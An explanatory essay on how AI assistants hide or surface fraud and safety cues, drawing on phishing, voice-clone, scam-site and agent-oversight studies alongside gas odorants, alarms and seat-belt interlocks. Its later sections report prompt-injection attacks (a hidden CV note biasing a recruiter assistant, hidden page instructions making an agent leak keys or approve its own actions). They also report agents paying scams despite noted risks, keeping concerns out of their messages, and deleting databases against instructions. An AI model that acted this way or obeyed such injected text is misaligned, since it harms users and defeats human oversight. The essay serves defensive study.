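Suppose a bookkeeper at a small building firm gets an email that appears to come from the firm's timber supplier. It asks for £8,400 and gives a new bank account, which belongs to a fraudster. The bookkeeper can open the email or rely on an assistant's summary: "Your timber supplier has sent an invoice for £8,400, due today. Its bank details have changed. Shall I pay it?"

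| Safety cue | Opening the email | Reading the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | It has a hyphen that the supplier's real address lacks | Only the supplier's name appears |
| Link | Pointing at it shows an unfamiliar website | The link is gone, or the assistant has already opened it |
| Odd wording | "Dear Customer", from a supplier who uses first names | The assistant has written its own sentences |
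| Time pressure | "Pay by 3 p.m. or we cancel tomorrow's delivery" | "Due today" |
| Bank account | An unfamiliar account number | "Its bank details have changed" |

The assistant's summary is accurate except that it presents as fact the email's unverified claim that the supplier sent the invoice.

A bookkeeper who opens the email may still miss all five cues. Losing one of them, time pressure, can even help, because it is a warning sign that also makes people act. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of research on simulated phishing, describes an analysis of nine test emails that a large UK public organisation sent to about 62,000 employees. Emails that used urgency or authority got more clicks. An assistant that shortens an urgent demand to "Due today" removes some of the pressure along with the warning.

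A fraudster can also use AI, which removes cues as the email is written. A language model can write fluently in the supplier's usual style, so even a bookkeeper who opens the message won't see an odd greeting. But better writing doesn't change the sender's address or who owns the bank account.

### AI-written phishing emails

Two experiments compared phishing emails written by AI with ones written by people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested 101 people. Their software used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to look up each target online and write a personal email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on about 7,700 university email addresses, using smaller models that anyone can run on their own hardware.

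| Type of email | Clicked in Heiding and colleagues' study | Clicked in Czybik and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |

The large gap between the studies' results is probably due to differences between their participants. Czybik and colleagues' recipients had received phishing training material a week before the first emails. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up for a study, so they had some reason to expect the emails they then got about research projects.

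In the larger study, AI-written text was no more effective than human text when both were generic. The human-written email was already fluent, so this doesn't show that fluency is harmless. Nobody tested whether a clumsy scam email worked better after a language model corrected it. AI clearly made it cheap to add personal detail. Czybik and colleagues took nearly 12 hours to write 100 tailored emails by hand, while the automated ones cost about three cents each.

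Phishing emails can also use personal detail instead of time pressure. People who clicked on the AI-personalised emails reported feeling little pressure to do so, although only 19 people in the whole study completed the survey. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of Heiding and colleagues' paper, suspicious participants most often gave the sender as the reason. A summary that shows the sender's name but not the address would remove this cue.

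### Cloned voices

A fraudster might also phone the bookkeeper to confirm the new account, using synthetic speech that imitates the supplier's voice. Software can make such a voice clone from a short recording.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices with a commercial service and tested 604 listeners. About half heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. The others heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50 percent.

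Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference. Their listeners labelled clones as human 58 percent of the time and real voices 62 percent, and in a second experiment 70 and 72 percent. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices harder to recognise.

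*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a newer study, found a lower acceptance rate. Its 1,290 listeners heard a clone and its real speaker as the same person 59 percent of the time. The same listeners matched two real recordings of one person only 69 percent of the time, so the lower rate doesn't mean clones have become worse. They also took two different people for the same person in 26 percent of judgments.

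People may struggle to tell AI voices from human ones because they rely on cues that software can now copy. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 16 clips of scam calls to 22 people, who identified the human and AI voices correctly only 37.5 percent of the time. Many had listened for pauses, emotion and filler words such as "um", but the researchers had written the same fillers into the scripts for both kinds of voice. With so few listeners and only two human speakers, the study can't show that people generally do worse than chance.

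Most of these listeners were judging strangers. A bookkeeper who talks to the supplier every week might do better, but during a real call they would have no particular reason to suspect a fake. Hanging up and calling the number on an old invoice is safer because it doesn't depend on recognising a voice.

### Agents on scam websites

An assistant that can pay for things may complete a fraudulent transaction itself. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave six AI models ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental, with no real money involved. Each site displayed evidence of the fraud before the final step, so an agent had a chance to notice it and stop.

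| Model | Runs in which the agent completed the fraudulent step |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% |

The agents were much better at recognising scams when the researchers asked them, in a separate test, whether each site was legitimate. They identified 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of those that had previously fooled them. An agent can therefore know how to recognise a scam but not use that knowledge while carrying out a task.

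In 45 percent of the runs that ended in fraud (220 of 492), the agent had mentioned a specific risk and gone ahead anyway. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count towards the rental, and then paid it. Agents that explained why they had continued usually cited the user's request. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a user reading its messages would not have seen it.

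The agents went ahead with 28 percent of scams involving a request for payment but only 2 percent of those involving a request for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. The fraudulent invoice sent to the bookkeeper is in the riskier group, since it is only a request for payment.

For three of the models, the researchers also added a one-sentence warning about possible scams to the user's request. The warning cut the rate of completed frauds by 24 percentage points and the rate of completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. Hiding the site's web address also made almost no difference, which suggests that the agents made little use of it.

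The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents are easier to deceive than people. Four of the six models were fast, inexpensive versions, and larger ones might do better. The researchers had to add the evidence of fraud to about half of the sites. An agent would have less evidence to use on a real site that shows no sign of fraud until after the payment.

Email agents can look safer in tests than they are. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six agents on phishing emails from old public collections, and the agents caught every one. When the researchers tailored new emails to each agent, four of the six did much worse, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still did well. The researchers then tried a more general set of emails on nine other agents. Four of these caught fewer than 10 percent of the emails and complied with more than 45 percent.

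The agents were better at catching emails that used urgency or authority than emails that looked like part of ongoing work. The same two features made the UK employees more likely to click. People and agents may therefore have different weaknesses, which would be a reason to use both, although Tan and colleagues' samples were small.

### Misleading designs and hidden instructions

A shopping site can mislead customers without being an outright scam. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) describes a test in which a site adds an unrequested donation to the shopping cart. A person at the checkout might notice that the total is too high, but a user who sees only the message "Order placed" cannot. In ScamWorld, sites with subscription traps succeeded against the six models in 12 to 38 percent of runs. *DECEPTICON* (2025), another study of misleading designs,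 raises the possibility that better reasoning and planning make agents easier to manipulate.

A web page, email or document can contain instructions that people don't see but that a model reads and may follow as if they came from the user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with assistants that the researchers had compromised, in some cases with hidden text. For example, a note concealed in a CV led a recruitment assistant to favour that candidate. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed anything wrong, and 2.7 percent correctly identified the attack.

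A recruiter who opened the CV would not have seen the note, but without an assistant the note could not have influenced the recruiter. The assistant therefore creates this hazard as well as hiding it. The remaining cue is an odd result, such as a weak candidate at the top of the list, which is hard to recognise without having read the CVs. Li and colleagues suggest that delegation also shifts people's attention from whether something, such as an unexpected email, is safe to whether the assistant has finished the job.

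### When an assistant notices more than a person

An assistant can check the sender's full address and the destination of every link in every message, which few people do. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a fake Facebook notice that looked ordinary at first glance. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, flagged the mismatch between the sender's name and address, as well as the suspicious links.

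Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a phishing detector on 381 emails. It was 97.25 percent accurate and raised no false alarms, but only 18 of the emails were genuine. A model that wrongly flagged 15 percent of genuine emails would still have had about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 18. The researchers had also asked the model to look for phishing, and ScamWorld shows how much worse agents can do when they are busy with another task. An assistant would probably catch more fraud if it ran a separate check before each payment.

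A Microsoft trial lets us compare people alone, an agent alone and the two together. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts worked without the agent, while others saw its verdicts and reasons. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono changed some verdicts to simulate an agent that was right 80 percent of the time on both measures below.

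| Who judged the emails | Malicious emails caught | Flagged emails that were malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 79% | 42% |
| Agent alone | 80% | 80% |
| Analysts reviewing only what the agent had flagged | 70% | 88% |

Analysts working with AI raised far fewer false alarms than analysts working alone, and they found at least three times as many malicious emails per minute. They caught somewhat fewer malicious emails overall, but this difference could be due to chance.

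The agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts did the most harm. Analysts who saw one missed the malicious email 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for analysts working alone. They could still see the email, its links and its attachments, so the agent had not removed any cues. The verdict apparently made them less likely to act on those cues, which is automation bias.

The trial's figures suggest that having analysts review the emails the agent cleared would have raised the share of malicious emails caught from 70 to about 81 percent. If they had judged those emails as well as analysts working without the agent did, the share would have been about 87 percent. Bono nevertheless concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing cleared emails, and Microsoft's product closes those cases without showing them to anyone. A company could have analysts check a sample of cleared emails without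 seeing the agent's verdict.

### Which cues an assistant can pass on

An assistant could pass on the sender's full address, the amount, the payee's name and account number, the destination of each link and the original text without interpreting them. Ordinary software can copy these from the message, so that the language model cannot omit them or tidy them up. Software can also compare the account number with those on earlier invoices. Few bookkeepers remember a supplier's account number, so this comparison would give them a better cue than opening the email.

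Copying a cue doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. An extra hyphen is easy to overlook even when the address is on the screen. If the fraudster has broken into the supplier's email account, the address may be genuine, and the new account number may be the only reliable sign of fraud.

An assistant has to judge what is unusual to spot odd wording, time pressure or a request that doesn't fit the relationship. It can still quote the sentence that raised the concern, such as a threat about tomorrow's delivery, so that the user can judge the sender's own words. *PiMRef* (2025), a phishing detector, does something similar by highlighting who an email claims to be from and what it asks the reader to do. Ten people who used its explanations rated them 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, though people can like an explanation without catching more fraud.

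A verdict such as "this looks safe" involves the most interpretation, and Microsoft's trial shows how it can mislead even professionals. A better summary of the invoice would leave open whether the supplier sent it: "An email from this address asks for £8,400, to an account you have never paid. You paid this supplier's last six invoices to a different account."

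## How well added sounds, warnings and automatic shut-offs work

Rewording an invoice summary restores some of the cues the bookkeeper lost, but they still have to read it and draw the right conclusion. Other remedies require different things of people. A continuous cue tracks the state of a machine or hazard throughout, while a warning comes only when something seems wrong. An interlock blocks the next step, and an automatic safeguard acts by itself.

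| Remedy | Example | What the person has to do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous cue | The smell of household gas, or an electric car's artificial sound | Be within range, sense the cue and know what it means | The person can't sense it, or something masks it |
| Warning | A seat-belt chime | Notice it, believe it and act in time | It is too brief, or so many are unnecessary that people ignore them |
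| Interlock | A car that won't start until the driver buckles up | Take the safe step | People bypass it, or it blocks them for no good reason |
| Automatic safeguard | An engine shut-off, or automatic park | Nothing at the time | It doesn't cover the situation, or people have come to depend on it |

### The smell of natural gas

Natural gas has almost no smell of its own, and in March 1937 it built up unnoticed in a school in New London, Texas. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a maintenance employee switched on an electric sander just before classes ended. The gas ignited and the building collapsed. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Meter-type Gas Odorizer* gives the death toll as 294, though other counts differ. Texas then required gas companies to add a smell, and the whole industry now does so, usually with mercaptan, which smells of rotten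 eggs.

The gas can explode at a concentration of about 5 percent in air, so people need to notice the smell well before it reaches that level. According to *Findings and Recommendations From the Joint NIST—AGA Workshop on Odor Masking*, US rules require that a person with a normal sense of smell be able to detect the gas at a fifth of that concentration, or 1 percent. Federal rules require periodic tests but don't specify a procedure, and companies' practices vary considerably.

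Unlike most designed signals, the added smell spreads with the gas, gets stronger as the gas builds up, and needs no sensor or battery in the home. ASME credits odorizers, the machines that add the smell, with giving natural gas a reputation as a safe fuel by the end of the Second World War. That reputation doesn't measure how many explosions the smell prevented, but nobody at New London had any comparable sign of the leak.

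An added odour does little for people who can't smell it. *The influences of age on olfaction* estimates that about half of Americans aged 65 to 80 have some loss of smell, as do three-quarters of those over 80. Many of them can still smell strong odours, but *The impact of olfactory loss on quality of life* (2025) reports that 20 to 31 percent of people over 70 cannot detect the odours of smoke and natural gas. They may not know this, since older people typically say that their sight and hearing have declined but their sense of smell has not.

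*Impact of olfactory disorders on personal safety and well-being* surveyed people with smell disorders about dangerous incidents in the previous five years. According to *The Need to Promote Olfactory Health in Public Health Agendas*, 15 percent reported at least one gas incident and 35 percent reported a gas scare. Without the rates for people who can smell normally, these figures can't show how much risk the disorders add.

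An electronic detector can warn people of a natural gas leak with a sound, so they don't have to rely on the smell. Rented homes in Britain and the US must have smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, but neither country requires a natural gas detector. The survey report recommends affordable gas detectors, and scratch-and-sniff cards to identify people who need one because they can't smell gas.

### The pulse oximeter's tone

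A pulse oximeter measures how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying, usually through a clip on the finger. During surgery it beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen level falls, as *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* explains. An anaesthetist who is busy with a breathing tube can therefore follow the patient's heart rate and oxygen level without looking at a screen.

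Unlike most designed signals, a pulse oximeter's variable-pitch tone changes with the process it monitors, as the sound of a pan does when it boils dry. This is close to the continual, unobtrusive feedback that Norman wanted from automation. *Pulse Oximetry*, a review of the technology, reports that anaesthetists in simulations detected low oxygen faster and intervened earlier with a variable pitch than with a fixed one. Both tones give the heart rate, so the improvement must come from the changing pitch. Simulations can't show how many patients this saves.

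The tone suits an operating theatre because someone who knows what it means is always within earshot. An anaesthetist with poor hearing, or anyone in a noisy room, could miss a small drop in pitch. The monitor displays the numbers, and American professional standards require an audible alarm as well.

### Brief and persistent seat-belt reminders

Seat-belt reminders offer some of the best evidence on how long a warning should last. From 1975, US cars had to sound a chime for four to eight seconds if the driver had not buckled up. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review for the US Congress, found no empirical justification for that length.

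A government study soon tested various seat-belt reminders in 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport. Researchers watched drivers leave and found that 12.8 percent of those with no reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 13.1 percent of those with an eight-second chime and light. The difference was small enough to be chance.

Ford introduced a longer seat-belt reminder on some model-year 2000 vehicles. About a minute after the first chime, it sounded again for six seconds, paused for 30, and repeated this for up to five minutes. Researchers who observed drivers arriving at 12 Oklahoma dealerships found that 76 percent of those with the new system wore belts, compared with 71 percent of those without it, according to Insurance Journal's *IIHS Puts Its Support Behind Belt Reminder* (2001). If the two groups were otherwise alike, the reminder led about one in six of the drivers who would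 have gone without a belt to wear one.

Kidd and Singer (2019), in *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, compared stronger measures with a reminder that chimed three times for seven seconds. The 49 participants sometimes drove unbelted and had recently received a police citation for it. They drove two cars for a week each, and the researchers added data from 32 drivers in an earlier study.

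| Device | Change in belt use |
|---|---|
| Reminder that sounds for 90 seconds | +30% |
| Reminder that sounds until the driver buckles up | +34% |
| Interlock that limits an unbelted driver to 15 mph | +33% |
| Interlock that prevents an unbelted driver from shifting gear | +16% (could be chance) |

Only 33 drivers tried the 90-second reminder, and 16 tried each of the next two devices, so the study is too small to rank the three. It does show that a persistent sound can work about as well as an interlock, at least for a week. Kidd's explanation, in *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), is that many people simply forget to buckle up. The article was published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers.

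NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) found that the vast majority of 2022 models exceeded the old minimum, with a front-seat warning lasting at least 90 seconds. The agency's new rule requires cars travelling at 10 km/h or more to sound a warning until the person buckles up. In an amendment with the same title, NHTSA (2026) postponed carmakers' deadline to September 2028.

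These seat-belt results may not carry over to a warning about a running engine. An unbelted driver stays within range of the chime and can stop it at once by buckling up, whereas a driver who leaves a keyless car running is walking away from the sound. The driver may also have left the engine on deliberately, in which case the warning is a nuisance alert.

### Alarms in intensive care

In hospitals, most warnings are unnecessary. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Of these, 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

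Specialist nurses reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. Even a true alarm may need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, 93 percent marked episodes too short to treat.

Drew and colleagues also describe a patient who died in another hospital after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alert fatigue had contributed to the death. Nurses tend to respond more slowly when a patient's monitor has recently given many unnecessary alarms, though a heavy workload could also explain the delay.

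A slow response to an alarm may reflect a nurse's judgment rather than fatigue. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 551 hours of care for 100 children. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or about one in 235, required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Nurses typically took several minutes to respond to an alarm, but when the alarm mattered they reached the patient in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The researchers inferred that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms were important.

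This skill probably depends on knowing the patients, since nurses responded faster to a child whose alarms they had answered before. A driver who hears a beep in a hired car has no such experience. Also, 50 important alarms are too few to show whether nurses would miss one in a thousand.

Hospitals can reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, but *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* warns that this makes monitors less sensitive to changes in the patient. Hospitals can also delay alarms so that brief ones never sound. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns, 87 percent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have eliminated those, but it would also have delayed every other alarm by 30 seconds for a baby who might be short of oxygen.

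Fewer alarms might not cure alert fatigue. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) write in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that fewer than 23 percent of intensive-care alarms call for action, but that nobody yet knows whether removing the others would make staff respond better.

### A worked example of missed hazards and nuisance alerts

Suppose, for illustration, that drivers leave a keyless car's engine running on purpose 99 times for every time they do it by accident. A warning sounds every time, so only 1 percent of warnings are useful. The carmaker then adds a sensor to detect when the driver means to leave the engine on, perhaps by checking for a passenger. The sensor suppresses 90 percent of warnings when the driver left the engine on deliberately, but it also suppresses 5 percent of warnings when the driver did so by accident, for example because a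 bag of shopping on the seat registers as a passenger.

| For every 100 times a driver leaves the engine running | Warning every time | Warning with the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings when the driver meant to | 99 | 9.9 |
| Warnings when the driver forgot | 1 | 0.95 |
| Total warnings | 100 | 10.85 |
| Share of warnings that are useful | 1% | About 9% |

The sensor removes almost 90 percent of the warnings, but about ten of every eleven that remain are unnecessary. Intentional cases are so common that even the small share the sensor misses outnumbers the accidents. For half the warnings to be useful, the sensor would have to suppress about 99 percent of the intentional cases.

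In return, 5 of every 100 forgetful drivers now get no warning. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the other 95 act on theirs. If drivers used to act on 60 percent of the warnings about accidents, the warnings ended 60 of every 100 accidents. With the sensor, slightly more than 63 percent of the 95 drivers who get a warning must act on it to end more accidents than before. Drivers who hear a tenth as many false warnings might well improve by that much, but Klopfenstein and colleagues' caution applies here too.

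The five drivers without a warning could also be worse off than if the car had never had one, because they may have come to rely on the beep.

The best balance between false alarms and missed warnings depends on how much harm each does. A few extra beeps on a driveway do far less harm than a death from carbon monoxide, which is a reason for the sensor to suppress fewer warnings. But this only helps if the beeps aren't so frequent that drivers start ignoring them.

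### The 1974 seat-belt interlock

From August 1973, NHTSA required new cars without automatic crash protection to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers had defeated earlier buzzers by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind the seat. The interlock therefore checked that someone had sat down before pulling out the belt.

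NHTSA had done little testing. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had paid for, which used rental cars. Drivers wore seat belts on 56 percent of trips with an interlock, about 50 percent with a reminder alone and 23 percent with neither. But people seldom tamper with rental cars, and a third of the drivers in each group with a device said they would disconnect it in their own car.

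At first the seat-belt interlock worked well in privately owned cars too. Observers at 138 sites saw 59 percent of drivers wearing belts in 1974 models, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models with buzzers. A separate survey of 19 cities found 67 percent belt use at first, but use fell as owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it.

The interlock was unpopular with the public. IIHS's *Safety Sells*, a history of crash protection, reports that NHTSA had received more than 400 letters by October 1973, over 98 percent of them opposed. The letter writers called it cumbersome, inconvenient and an infringement of individual rights. Car dealers complained of lost sales, and garages helped owners disable it. General Motors, Chrysler and others had warned NHTSA that unreliable interlocks would annoy customers, but the agency dismissed this as speculation. When the House debated the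 interlock in August 1974, members told stories of motorists stranded by faulty ones. The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, and President Gerald Ford signed the law that October.

The law also prohibited NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, and Congress did not relax these restrictions until 2012. For 38 years, the backlash against an interlock kept the agency from requiring the persistent reminders that later worked about as well. Carmakers could still fit them voluntarily, as Ford did.

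The Transportation Research Board concluded that a potentially effective device can be so intrusive that it has no effect, because people disable it, avoid buying it or get it banned. The interlock that makes drivers shift into park before removing the key has survived much better than the 1974 seat-belt interlock. Drivers nearly always want to shift into park anyway, whereas most Americans in 1974 did not want to wear a belt and had to do so even to move the car a few metres.

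Interlocks might now meet less resistance, since about nine in ten people in front seats wear belts, but the evidence is mixed. Kidd and Singer's participants found interlocks less acceptable than reminders after driving with them for a week. In a second IIHS study, people found interlocks and reminders equally acceptable, but they tried each only on a short drive, which gave the interlock fewer chances to go wrong.

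Two participants reported that the speed-limiting interlock had suddenly slowed the car because it mistook groceries or other objects for an unbelted passenger. Two thought a sudden slowdown had almost caused a crash. More people evaded this interlock than the reminders, and IIHS notes that determined drivers buckle the belt behind their back or sit on it.

### Whether people come to depend on automatic safeguards

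An automatic safeguard avoids many of these problems because the person doesn't have to notice or do anything. But drivers who know the car will switch itself off may become less careful about pressing the button, and then be in danger when the safeguard fails or they borrow a car without one.

Automatic seat belts may be an example of people relying on an added safety device. Some cars from the mid-1970s onwards had a shoulder belt that moved into place by itself and a lap belt that the occupant had to fasten. Many people left the lap belt off, which meant they could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. The Transportation Research Board blames inconvenience and forgetfulness, though people may also have thought the automatic belt was enough. Most drivers at the time didn't fasten ordinary belts either, so the unfastened lap belts are weak evidence that people depended on the automatic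 one.

Microsoft's trial with phishing emails is better evidence because it had a comparison group. When the agent wrongly cleared a dangerous email, analysts who saw its verdict were much more likely to miss the threat than analysts working alone. The Asiana crash supports the same conclusion, since the trainee trusted the autothrottle to maintain the speed. Both cases involve people monitoring a system as part of their job, but nobody seems to have measured whether drivers forget to switch off their cars more often once the cars have an automatic shut-off.

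Even if drivers come to depend on a safeguard, it may still be worth having. If a shut-off works in 95 percent of the cases where a driver forgets to turn off the engine, drivers would have to forget 20 times as often to leave as many engines running as they would without it. If it works in only half the cases, perhaps because many drivers leave the fob in the car, forgetting twice as often would cancel the benefit. Dependence is therefore most dangerous when a safeguard misses many cases and its users don't know which ones.

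A silent safeguard can also keep people from learning that they made a mistake. A driver whose car switches itself off overnight finds it off in the morning, as usual, and has no reason to be more careful next time. A message sent only after an automatic shut-off would tell the driver about the mistake and would rarely be a nuisance. Carmakers could also use records of shut-offs to test whether drivers come to depend on them, by checking whether shut-offs become more frequent the longer a driver has owned the car.

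## Interfaces that show people what an AI agent is doing

A driver getting out of a car only needs to know whether the engine is off, but someone supervising an AI agent may need to know what it is about to change, whether it is still doing what they asked, and whether its final report is true. An interface can show this before the agent acts, while it works, at a risky step, or after it finishes.

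### Before and during the work

An editable plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent spends time on it. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. "Delete the test accounts" is a sensible plan for the online shop, even if the agent's search then matches 12,000 accounts instead of 40. A preview that runs the search first and shows the number of matches could reveal the mistake. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends such dry runs, along with drafts and deletions that go to a recycle bin.

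Developers also give agents instructions that limit what they may do, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). These instructions work only if the agent follows them, and the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database did not follow its instructions.

While an agent works, a live view of its screen gives the most detail, but only to someone who is watching. A status display with labels such as "working" and "waiting for you" takes only a glance to read, but can't show whether the work is correct.

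Sound could reach a user who is doing something else. A computer could tick quietly when an agent reads a file and play a low note when it deletes one. In the Windows junctions case, with 470 deletions a second, the notes would have merged into a buzz. *Real-time, EDM-inspired sonification of the activity of a supercomputer* (2026) describes turning a supercomputer's activity into dance music, on the grounds that people can follow sound without actively monitoring it. Sounds for AI agents would need their own tests, because an agent's deletions may be routine in one task and disastrous in the next, whereas a pulse oximeter's tone tracks one number that anaesthetists understand well.

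### At risky steps and afterwards

Asking for approval only before irreversible or costly actions could greatly reduce the number of permission prompts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions, in which agents took 355,942 actions. Only 1,148 of these matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Asking before each one would have produced an average of about one prompt every five sessions. However, the pattern would probably have missed the command that deleted PocketOS's database, because that command went to a hosting company's systems.

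*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a finer test that sorts actions into five classes by how the user could recover from them. By default, its software asks for approval in the three classes that are hardest to undo. But people don't always agree on what is risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Any fixed threshold will therefore produce too many approval requests for some users and too few for others.

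After an agent finishes, a short record of its changes shows the user what to check, and an undo button lets them reverse those changes. But undo has limits that the button may not show. Restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work, as *Can You Undo It?* notes, and people may already have read a public message by the time it's deleted. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo screen that previews what it will restore and marks what it can't, such as a completed payment.

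### How Magentic-UI plans, acts and asks

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that combines several of these designs. A lead agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns steps to other agents, which browse the web, write code or handle files.

In one example, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work. If the request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan in plain language. The employee can edit the plan, perhaps to correct the booking link or pick-up point, and nothing happens until they accept it.

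The screen then splits in two. One half lists the agents' actions under each step of the plan, and the other shows the browser they are using. The employee can pause the work at any time, take over the browser to choose a different seat, and then hand control back. The orchestrator can also ask the employee for help, but its instructions are to try the other agents first.

Before each action, a component called ActionGuard determines whether the action needs approval, starting from the label the developers gave that type of action.

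| Developers' label | Example | What ActionGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a language model judge whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Lets the action go ahead |

The middle label is necessary because a click can open a menu or place an order. If the language model misclassifies a click that places an order as one that opens a menu, the user sees no prompt. Mozannar and colleagues' evaluations did not measure how often the model makes this mistake.

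A plan also shows less about an agent's clicks than people might expect. The median plan had only two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks, and Mozannar and colleagues often found that an agent did more within a step than the step's description implied.

### What the tests of Magentic-UI measured

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with simulated users. On 162 questions that could require web browsing, files or code, it answered 30.3 percent correctly by itself. It answered 51.9 percent correctly with help from a simulated user, a language model given a human-written plan for each question. Magentic-UI asked for help on only 10 percent of the questions, which suggests that a little well-timed advice can improve accuracy substantially.

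The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever Magentic-UI failed to give one, which happened on 18 percent of the questions. Some of the improvement may have come from those answers rather than supervision. A simulated user doesn't get bored or look away, so the result can't show how well a person would supervise.

Twelve people then used Magentic-UI for an hour each. They gave it a usability score of about 75 out of 100, though only five said they would like to use it frequently. Half thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two would have liked more approvals than were strictly needed.

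In a safety test, the team tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None worked against the standard version. When the team disabled the protections, hidden instructions could make the agent send out private keys, or log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. A permission prompt therefore protects the user only if the agent can't answer it. The standard version also isolated the agent from the user's files and accounts, so the test doesn't show how much of the protection came from the prompts.

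The evaluation did not measure whether Magentic-UI saved people time, or how well its users would stay attentive over weeks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people caught the agent's mistakes, from what appear to be the same 12 sessions. Of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

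### Whether better displays help people catch errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested other ways of presenting an agent's work. They gave 12 people finished answers, each with one of three summaries. People caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also took the longest with the checklist, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each type of summary came with different tasks, which could explain the differences in results.

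People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price.

The researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with Magentic-UI's original one. Twelve other people each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

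| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
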